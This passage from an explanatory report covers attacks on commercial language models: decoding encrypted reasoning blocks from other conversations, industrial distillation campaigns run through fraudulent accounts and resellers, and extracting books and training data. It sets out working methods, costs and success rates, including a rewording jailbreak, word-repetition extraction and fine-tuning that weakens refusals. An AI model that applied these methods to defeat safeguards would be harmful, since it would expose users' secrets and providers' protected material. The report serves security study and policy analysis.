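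The public logs provide better evidence. The researchers recovered 704 private items from the hidden reasoning in real users' sessions, and 640 of them also appeared in the visible conversation. A decoding model that received only the block could hardly have guessed so many names and keys correctly. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, which could compare the copies with the originals, later confirmed that the attack paths were real.

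### What extraction cost

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces would cost about $720, or 7.2 cents per trace. They assume 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens for each trace, or 120 million of each in total. At Claude Haiku 4.5's prices, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $6, so 120 million of each cost $720.

The estimate leaves out the cost of generating the traces. At the $20 per million output tokens assumed in earlier examples, that would add $2,400, for a total of $3,120. Failed attempts would add more. The total is still small compared with the $120,000 of labour in the rival firm example, so at these prices token costs would not have deterred a developer who wanted the traces. An attacker who found the blocks in public logs would avoid the $2,400, and the provider would see no unusual traffic to its strongest model.

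### Passwords and personal data in public logs

The researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They report finding 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Those from real users' sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Much of the rest came from test sessions about invented people.

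Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block. A common cause was a user asking the agent to remove private information before publication. In its hidden reasoning, the agent listed the items to remove, and the user then published that list without being able to see it.

These totals are approximate. A language model labelled the items, and the headline figures add up to 549, although the researchers elsewhere count 704 items for real users alone. Of those 704, the 64 that did not appear in the visible conversation probably matter most, because an attacker could have found the other 640 with an ordinary text search. Users may have deleted some of the 64 secrets from the visible text, and the decoding model may have made up others.

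At 7.2 cents per block, decoding all the blocks would have cost at most about $22,700, or $355 for each of the 64 items. Most blocks were probably much shorter than 12,000 tokens, so the actual cost would be lower. A criminal would still do better to search the visible text first and decode only the sessions that seemed likely to contain something valuable.

### After disclosure

The researchers told the providers about their attacks before publishing in August 2026, and afterwards the attacks no longer worked. By then other people had tried the same approach. OpenAI says a campaign it detected in July included attempts to have a model in one conversation decode reasoning from another. It attributes the campaign partly to people associated with Moonshot AI.

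A related route stayed open for longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security company Xint discovered it in August. OpenAI's API can compact a long conversation by having a model condense it into a shorter encrypted item. OpenAI had stopped customers from passing reasoning blocks directly to other models, but Xint could still get reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol into a compacted item and recover it through an older model. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. To close this kind of leak, an operator therefore has to check every feature that stores or transforms a conversation.

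### Comparing the remedies

A provider can keep the traces on its own servers, bind each block to the place it came from, or train its models not to repeat hidden reasoning. The table compares these remedies and lists the three kinds of binding separately.

| Remedy | Attacker using their own blocks | Attacker using someone else's blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store traces on the server | Stopped if the server checks the conversation and model | Stopped if the server checks the account | Storage, a more complex API, and keeping data that some customers want deleted |
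| Bind blocks to the user | Not stopped | Stopped | Other people cannot continue a shared session |
| Bind blocks to the conversation | Has to replay the whole conversation | Has to replay the whole conversation | Harder to edit, branch or shorten a conversation |
| Bind blocks to the model | Has to get the reasoning from the original model | Has to get the reasoning from the original model | Customers lose the reasoning when they switch models |
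| Train models to refuse | Less likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed | Training every model that can read the blocks, and some mistaken refusals |

With server storage, the customer receives only a random reference number. Panfilov and colleagues say this prevents replay, but it does so only if the server checks who is using the number and where. Otherwise an attacker could replay the number instead of the block. Storage need not be expensive. At four bytes per token, a 12,000-token trace takes 48 kilobytes, so a billion traces would fill 48 terabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, that is about $1,000 a month before backups. The more serious obstacles are probably the extra engineering and the provider's promise to some customers to keep nothing.

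Binding a block to a user is cheap, because the server already knows which account is making the request. Binding it to a conversation takes more work. The researchers propose giving each block a fingerprint that depends on the one before it. If t(n) is the fingerprint of block n, then, leaving out some random values that they add for security,

t(n+1) = H(user, conversation, H(t(n)))

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that changes if any part of the input changes. A block that an attacker moves to another conversation will have the wrong fingerprint, but so will a legitimate block if the customer has deleted an earlier one to save space. The researchers suggest arranging the fingerprints in a tree, so that the server can still check the remaining blocks after a deletion. They acknowledge that an attacker could replay a complete conversation in order, so it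 also helps to stop weaker models from reading the blocks.

None of these changes protects blocks that people have already published. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old encryption key and refuse any block that depends on it. Customers then can't resume their old sessions unless the provider first lets them prove that they own their old blocks and exchange them for new ones.

Refusal training is still necessary because the original model has to read its own reasoning to continue a task. A provider could avoid the problem by deleting the reasoning after each answer. Several already offer this, but the model then has to redo any reasoning it left out of the answer, so the customer waits longer and pays for more tokens.

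### OpenAI's test of its own defences

OpenAI combined several of these measures in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, the API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Older models can't read the reasoning. OpenAI also trained the new models to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers that look for attacks in the input and leaked reasoning in the output.

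OpenAI then used six models as automated attackers, which adapted their methods to the responses they got. The table shows their average success rate.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

For earlier requests, the average number of attempts per success rose from about two to 500. If each attempt cost 7.2 cents and the attacker could recognise a success, the cost per trace would rise from 13 cents to $36, and 10,000 traces would cost $360,000. Attacking the current request would take about 111 attempts per trace, but each attempt would use the more expensive model. Most rival developers would do better to rebuild approximate traces from the visible answers, which costs far less than either attack.

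Unlike outside testers, OpenAI has the original traces and can check a copy against them word for word. The test is therefore good evidence that these attackers, using the methods they tried, now succeed much less often. But OpenAI chose the attackers, decided what counted as success and had a commercial interest in the result. It also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the two sets of figures don't show which measure helped most. Automated attackers might also miss a route like the one Xint found, which required noticing that an apparently unrelated feature handled the same data. An independent test with access to the original traces would be more convincing.

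Anthropic reported a similar improvement in October. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes its claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Unlike a laboratory test, this result concerns real attackers, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Anthropic also says its safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of legitimate requests, a service that handles ten million of them a day could wrongly block up to 10,000.

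### What customers lose

Customers pay for hidden reasoning but can't check what they have bought. They can compare the billed token count with the length of the encrypted block, which grows with the amount of reasoning, but a match shows only that the provider sent something of about the right size. If the provider stored the traces on its servers instead, customers couldn't make even this comparison.

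The summaries that providers offer instead may be misleading. Panfilov and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning on a geometry problem with the summary from Anthropic's API. The summary describes the model working through the problem step by step, but in the decoded trace the model begins by recognising a known competition question and stating the correct answer. A customer choosing a model for its mathematical ability could easily think it had worked out an answer that it had remembered. The researchers saw many unfaithful summaries but did not measure how common they are.

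Customers also can't see which of their own secrets are in the blocks on their computers. The researchers recommend deleting the blocks before sharing a log, but then nobody can continue the session with its reasoning intact.

These are good reasons to let customers see more, though publishing every trace would give rivals training data and expose the dangerous details that some traces contain. The researchers suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. A provider that waited until open-weight models had caught up would give away much less to its rivals, but it would still have to decide what to do about the dangerous details.

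## Copying campaigns and the trade in accounts

American providers say that Chinese AI companies have used these methods, and simpler ones, to copy their models on a commercial scale. Only the providers can see the requests, so most of the published figures come from them.

### What the providers reported in 2026

TechInformed reports that on 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. In the memo, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar complaints about other Chinese developers and university laboratories. On 13 February, Google disclosed a campaign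 of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts mentioned earlier. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger figures. On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts in July to extract hidden reasoning.

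Most of the numbers in the table are minimums.

| Accused, and month of report | Target | Volume | Accounts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | Claude | 150,000 exchanges | Not given | Having Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished ones |
| Moonshot AI, February | Claude | 3.4 million | Hundreds | Collecting tool use and programming, later reasoning |
| MiniMax, February | Claude | 13 million | Not given | Collecting tool use and programming |
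| Unnamed, February | Gemini | 100,000 prompts | Not given | Pressing the model to reveal its reasoning |
| Alibaba, September | Claude | 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | A fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot AI, September | Claude | 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Forwarding customers' requests, and replaying hidden reasoning |
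| DeepSeek, September | Claude | 12.1 million in 14 days | Not given | The same two methods |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), September | Claude | 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day operation | Extracting reasoning, then having Claude clean it up |
| Xiaomi, September | Claude | 400,000 in 20 days | 1,500 | Running its own users' saved sessions through Claude |
| People associated with Moonshot AI, for part of the activity, September | OpenAI's models | 16,000 requests in two days | 4,000 | Having a model transcribe encrypted reasoning from another conversation |

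These volumes are not directly comparable. An agent working on one programming task may send dozens of requests, and Anthropic may count each as an exchange. At 30 requests per task, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about five million tasks. OpenAI's 16,000 requests are far fewer, but each was an attempt to get a full reasoning trace, and the experiments described earlier used only 10,000 examples to improve a small model. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts succeeded. It later found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

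Some of the figures also overlap. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic told two senators in a letter of 10 June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000 in the earlier period, and is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the traffic peaked at nearly three million a day.

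The account numbers are harder to reconcile. In the letter, Anthropic counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, but in September it put the first of Alibaba's two pools at nearly 5,000. The second pool may have been much larger. Anthropic also found that some accounts in the second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it may have revised its view of who was using which accounts.

### Ways to get access

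Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory needs accounts that seem to belong to somebody else. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which hide the source of traffic by passing it through home internet connections. Most of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. In February Anthropic said fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups.

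Other routes put a company between the copier and the provider. Cloud platforms sell some providers' models alongside their own services, and aggregators offer many providers' models through one endpoint. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, warns that aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. Some intermediaries also have agreements under which the provider keeps no copy of the prompts. Anthropic found that a platform for virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve had used such an agreement to hide the virologists' questions.

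Resellers manage the accounts for their customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. A laboratory can also combine several routes. In July, Asia Times reported an accusation that Moonshot had built a platform for switching quickly between routes.

Sharing subscriptions can be cheaper than paying by the token. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. At the 6.4 cents per exchange assumed earlier, each account's daily use was worth about $55. A subscription at an assumed $200 a month would pay for itself in under four days, if its usage limits allowed that many requests. Anthropic doesn't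 say how many of the accounts were subscriptions, but at that rate a copier might want them even if the provider closes each one within a week or two.

### Other people's conversations

Moonshot also got prompts from its own customers. According to Anthropic, it silently sent some requests for its Kimi model to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. At 6.4 cents each, they would have cost about $19,000, and the customers' fees would have covered part of that. Forwarding requests also gives the copier realistic, varied prompts that it doesn't have to write.

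DeepSeek was more selective. It searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code, which programmers can connect to other companies' models, and forwarded some of those users' requests to Claude Opus. This would have favoured long programming tasks, which are more useful than casual questions for training an agent.

Forwarding customers' requests puts those customers at risk. Moonshot and DeepSeek both sent customers' secrets to an American competitor this way. Moonshot's requests contained working credentials from several major Chinese companies, and DeepSeek's included credentials for a Russian government database. The expected penalty for copying therefore includes the possible loss of those customers' trust.

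Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, then ran the saved sessions through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect more sessions, because most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but a company might also extend a trial because the model is popular.

Some laboratories buy logs that others have collected. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from the applications and routing services that logged them. Lawfare describes such logs as a by-product of the Chinese AI market. Selling them also gives a reseller a second source of income, which may help it undercut the provider's prices.

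Anthropic says MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. The concealed ownership is more suspicious than the product range, which is weak evidence on its own because customers of a grey-market reseller mostly want models they can't buy directly.

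### Stolen keys

An API key is a long code that a program sends with each request, and the provider bills the key's owner. Developers sometimes leave keys in software they publish. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords. He belonged to a cluster that Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. One attacker in the cluster used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic doesn't give the bill, but at 6.4 cents a request, one request a second for three weeks would cost about $116,000.

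In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, alleging that they had used customers' stolen keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service. It said that some of them sold this access along with software for making images that the service's filters should have blocked. Two months later, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The same key can be used for any purpose, including distillation, although neither case involved it. Anthropic says the resellers serving Chinese labs often use stolen keys as well as stolen payment cards. It doesn't publish resale prices, so the discount in the next calculation is an assumption.

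### What 151 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic doesn't say how long Alibaba's exchanges were, and the bill depends heavily on their length. The table uses the earlier prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

| Kind of exchange | Input tokens | Output tokens | Bill at list price | Bill at a tenth of list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question and answer | 500 | 500 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
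| The exchange assumed earlier | 1,000 | 3,000 | $9.7 million | $1.0 million |
| One step of an agent's task | 20,000 | 1,000 | $15.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Hard problem with the reasoning written out | 1,000 | 10,000 | $30.8 million | $3.1 million |

A discount on repeated input would reduce the third bill considerably, because an agent resends most of the same text at every step. If 90% of its input cost a tenth of the usual price, the total would fall from $15.1 million to $5.3 million. Even 25,000 accounts at $4 each would add only $100,000.

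The middle of this range is well below the cost of training a leading model. The computing time for Llama 3 405B would cost about $62 million by the earlier estimate, and Music Business Worldwide puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is lower than three of the four list-price bills in the table, but it covers only the final training run of its V3 model.

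But Alibaba still had to build the Qwen models that learned from the answers, so the API bill was an extra cost. That bill is better compared with the cost of getting similar examples elsewhere. Paying people to demonstrate five million tasks at $50 per task would cost $250 million. Having an open model attempt them would cost far less, but its solutions would be worse on the hardest tasks, where a leading developer most needs examples.

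If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 3,000 output tokens, they would total 453 billion tokens, about 3% of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 405B. The same calculation gave 0.3% for the February campaigns. Alibaba could hardly have used all 453 billion tokens as carefully chosen final training material, and it probably discarded many of them.

Music Business Worldwide also cites a Bloomberg report that American officials put the laboratories' losses from distillation in the billions of dollars. The five campaigns for which Anthropic's September report gives volumes total 190 million exchanges, worth about $12 million at 6.4 cents each. If the officials are right, nearly all of the loss must come from sales lost to the copied models, which are much harder to estimate than unpaid bills.

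### How good the attributions are

Anthropic's evidence that employees of the accused companies used Claude seems fairly strong. In February, Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it cited technical evidence and, less convincingly, timing. The requests fitted MiniMax's public product plans, and nearly half the traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but a reseller's ordinary customers might also have switched that quickly.

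It is harder to show what a company did with the answers. The companies may have revealed this themselves, because they used Claude to help build their training software. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. It also claims that Zhipu's employees switched from Claude Fable to other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Records of such sessions could show directly where the copied text went, but Anthropic describes the sessions without publishing them, so outsiders can't check its interpretation.

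OpenAI is more cautious, attributing a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but saying it is unclear whether all the operators were a single actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. The technique doesn't identify the operators either, since Panfilov's team was testing a similar one in early July. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot replayed Claude's hidden reasoning in the same way gives OpenAI's attribution some support. That support is weaker because the two companies have agreed to share information about distillation and may have influenced each other's conclusions.

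The providers have good reasons to withhold details. A copier who learned what had exposed it would change its behaviour, and the records contain other people's conversations. But the providers also want government action. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories for distillation and restrict their access to advanced chips. An outside investigator could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement and report whether they support the providers' identification of the copiers. This would help more than another count of exchanges.

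### The agencies' advisory

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than the companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of the six firms' development strategy. They also say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

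The agencies infer this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. As with the February campaigns, scale doesn't show how much the copying helped, which would take evidence of what the companies trained on and what they gained from it. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and skills involved but give no account records, samples of copied text or explanation of how they know. They may have classified evidence. They may also have relied on Anthropic and OpenAI, in which case the advisory doesn't independently confirm what those two companies say.

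Some of the dates can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. It could have used GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model to train the original versions of V3 and R1, but none of the listed Claude, Gemini or Grok models.

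A fairly innocent explanation is that the agencies meant later versions, for which DeepSeek kept the old names. These include an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. That would make the list plausible, but the period should then run to the end of 2025. The advisory would then have little bearing on the original R1, the model that persuaded many people that China was catching up cheaply.

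The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. Gemini 3 Pro's outputs could only have helped a later version, such as M2.1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so training on its outputs doesn't extract anything OpenAI restricts.

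The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its September report. It says that the campaigns it attributes to particular laboratories targeted its Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. That case appears to involve Zhipu, which gave up on Fable because of the model's safeguards. Either the agencies know something that Anthropic left out, or one of the accounts is wrong.

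These errors suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against public release dates, so the advisory is not a reliable source for which model a company copied, or when. The accusations may still be true, since Anthropic accuses five of the same six companies, with more detail and without the impossible dates.

### Denials and counter-accusations

Moonshot's denial in July concerned only Kimi K3. It could be true even if Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, since Moonshot might have used the answers for another model or hardly used them. Chinese officials offered that month to act on proven theft, which puts the burden of proof on American companies that are reluctant to publish their evidence.

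Critics also accuse the American companies of doing much the same thing. Fortune (2026) asked where to draw the line between Chinese laboratories' conduct and standard industry practice. Three music publishers are suing Anthropic in two cases, one of which covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. BMG has brought a third case. All four companies say Anthropic copied lyrics to train Claude without a licence. Anthropic is contesting the claims and argues that its use was fair under copyright law.

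The comparison is reasonable for the training itself, since in both cases a company learns from material whose owner objects. It is less convincing as a defence of the accounts, because Anthropic's complaint also concerns false identities, stolen payment cards and broken terms of service, which would be wrong even if training on the answers were legal. A laboratory that bought logs from a vendor has a better defence on that point than one that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts, although the users in those logs may never have agreed to the sale.

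## Extracting training data, system prompts and other users' prompts

Some attackers want text that a model has seen, such as a page from a book in the training data, the system prompt of a popular app, or another customer's question. They can get the first two by sending requests to the API. They can learn about other customers' questions by watching encrypted traffic or measuring how quickly the server responds.

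### Why models memorise some text

Each time a passage comes up in training, training adjusts the model's weights to make each correct next token slightly more likely. If the passage appears once among trillions of tokens, this rarely has much lasting effect. But a software licence, a famous speech or a popular novel may appear on thousands of web pages, so the adjustment is repeated thousands of times. Eventually the model can continue the passage from its opening words, which researchers call memorisation.

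To reproduce a passage exactly, the model has to get every token right. The probabilities of the individual tokens multiply, so a small increase in each one makes the whole passage much more likely. The table shows this for 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of reproducing all 50 in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | About 1 in 10^15 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
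| 0.99 | 60.5% |

Developers therefore often remove duplicates from their training data. Liu and colleagues warn that this can backfire. In a small model trained on company emails, they found that repetitive text, such as form letters, was easy to extract, but so was text unlike anything else in the collection. Removing near-copies may make the remaining copy more unusual, and so easier to extract. This is an inference from correlations in one small model, so developers should probably still remove duplicates but measure the risk again afterwards.

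### What counts as extraction

Exact extraction reproduces the original word for word, while approximate extraction allows small differences, up to a limit the tester sets. A targeted attacker wants one particular text and often already has its opening, whereas an untargeted attacker accepts any protected passage.

A publisher preparing a lawsuit needs to extract specific text, but an approximate copy of a chapter may serve as well as an exact one. A criminal looking for personal details may accept anyone's, but they have to be exact, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

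Untargeted attacks are easier because extracting any protected passage counts as success. Suppose an endpoint meets Liu and colleagues' standard with *b* = 30, so that extracting a given passage takes at least 2^30 requests on average, or about a billion. If there are *M* protected passages, the chance that one request produces any of them could be as high as *M* × 2^−*b*. With about a million passages (2^20), the guaranteed minimum average falls to 2^10, or about 1,000 requests.

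### How repeated attempts add up

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the passage in the second row of the table above, p is 0.5%. If each attempt sends 100 tokens and receives 50, an attempt costs 0.14 cents at the prices assumed in earlier examples.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
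| 1 | 0.5% | $0.0014 |
| 100 | 39% | $0.14 |
| 500 | 92% | $0.70 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | $1.40 |

The formula applies only if the answers vary. With greedy decoding, the same prompt gets the same answer, so the attacker has to raise the temperature or change the prompt. The attacker also has to recognise a correct answer. A publisher can compare each answer with the book, but a criminal who wants an unknown phone number may get a dozen plausible ones with no way to tell which is right.

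### The first experiments

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration of training data extraction from a large language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out likely copies of training data using membership inference, a way of guessing whether a text was in the training data. They checked 1,800 candidates and found memorised text in 604 of them.

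Since then, researchers have usually tested for memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from a known document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. This works poorly on chatbots, which tend to answer a fragment of text instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced memorised text.

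Without access to the training data, the researchers counted an answer as extracted only if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in a large collection of web text. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200, or two cents each, and the longest ran to slightly over 4,000 characters. The attack was cheap but untargeted, so it was more useful to researchers than to anyone seeking a particular document. A criminal would have had to sift through a lot of ordinary web text to find anything worth selling.

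### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models through their ordinary APIs, without logprobs (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

The researchers first gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that randomly changes the wording of a request and resends it until one version works. Once a model had started, they kept asking for more of the book, without supplying any more of its text, until the model refused, the book ended or the query budget ran out.

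To avoid coincidental matches, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs exclude the jailbreak.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
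| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and usually report one run. A model that refuses to continue may still have memorized the rest of the book. GPT-4.1 refused after the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals.

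The number of jailbreak attempts gives a rough idea of how much a request limit would help. If about one in 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 succeeded, an attacker limited to 1,000 attempts would succeed 18% of the time, and one with 10,000 would succeed 86% of the time. That rate is uncertain because it comes from a single success, but it suggests that a limit in the hundreds would stop most attackers who use only this method.

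Most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book, even though the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised. Claude did reproduce more than 94% of three other books: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, and for a novel published after the models' training data ended, which the researchers had included to check the method.

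The providers have since released newer models, so the percentages describe older ones. The researchers told the four companies about the attack in September 2025, and three months later it still worked on some of the systems.

Copyright owners have the most reason to use this method, because the extracted text could serve as evidence in court. Readers can buy a copy of a book for less than the $120 spent on Claude, and rival developers can get books for training more cheaply elsewhere. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two American cases, against Anthropic and Meta, noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence of models reproducing their books. In a German case against OpenAI, the court ruled that both memorised text inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed.

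Extracting even a small percentage of a work can matter in court. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. The music publishers' larger claim against Anthropic is about $150,000 per song, so a publisher could justify spending thousands of dollars on requests to get one clear page of lyrics. The court may also consider how hard the text was to extract. Text that a model produces for anyone who asks is probably better evidence than text it produced only after 5,000 attempts to break its safeguards.

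### How fine-tuning changes the risk

Providers usually train models not to recite protected text, but the memorised text may remain in the weights. A customer with access to fine-tuning may be able to weaken the effect of that training.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows this with GPT-4o. When researchers gave the ordinary model a plot summary of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*, it wrote new text that fitted the plot, but a fine-tuned copy given the same summary reproduced substantial passages word for word. The scoring counts only words in long runs that match the book and excludes any that were already in the prompt.

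Anyone repeating such a test has to keep the target book out of the fine-tuning examples, or the model may learn the book from those examples. If the test is sound, fine-tuning gives a copyright owner a way to get around the provider's refusals. Providers that offer fine-tuning should test fine-tuned copies as well as the original model. Limiting who can fine-tune also helps, but it affects many honest customers.

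Fine-tuning data also needs protection. If a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails and then lets other people use it, those people may be able to extract the emails, even if the emails weren't in the original model's training data. A small fine-tuning set is at particular risk if the model is trained on it many times, for the same reason that repeated web text is.

### Telling whether a text was in the training data

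Membership inference tries only to determine whether the developer trained the model on a particular text. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text by averaging −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A low average suggests that the text was in the training data. But any model predicts clichés well, so better tests compare the average with that of another model that was not trained on the text.

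The attacker must already have the text, and learns only whether the model was trained on it, usually without certainty. They also need logprobs for the text's own tokens. If the endpoint returns logprobs only for tokens it generates, the attacker can send each prefix of the text as a separate request and check whether the real next token is among those listed. This takes 500 requests for a 500-token passage, and it doesn't work on an endpoint that returns only text.

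Liu and colleagues show that it is a mistake to use membership tests, as owners sometimes do, to check whether a model is safe from extraction, because the two risks depend on different quantities. Membership inference works when training on a text has made it much more likely, while extraction works when the text's likelihood after training is high, whatever it was before. The figures in this table are invented.

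| Text | Probability without training on it | Probability after training | Increase | Average attempts to extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from a famous speech | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 times | 2 |
| Obscure phone number | 10^−9 | 10^−5 | 10,000 times | 100,000 |

The speech is easy to extract but gives a membership test little to detect, while the phone number is the reverse.

The same distinction limits differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. A setting called ε controls how strict it is. If p₀ is the probability of a text without training on it, one form of the guarantee says that the probability after training is at most

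e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

With a fairly strict ε of 1, the phone number is very well protected, because its probability can't exceed about 3 × 10^−9. The speech's probability could still rise from 0.4 to 0.64. The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so it is much weaker for text that appears in thousands of records. When Liu and colleagues tried this kind of training on GPT-2, it reduced extraction, but lowering ε added little, especially for short passages.

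Membership inference is still useful to a novelist deciding whether to sue, or to someone checking whether a medical model was trained on a particular patient's record. For a court, a long extracted passage is stronger evidence, because it shows that the text was in the training data and that the model can reproduce it. Short matches are weaker evidence because a model can predict a common phrase or reproduce words quoted elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that some passages outside the training data were also easy to extract for these reasons.

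### Measuring the risk for an endpoint

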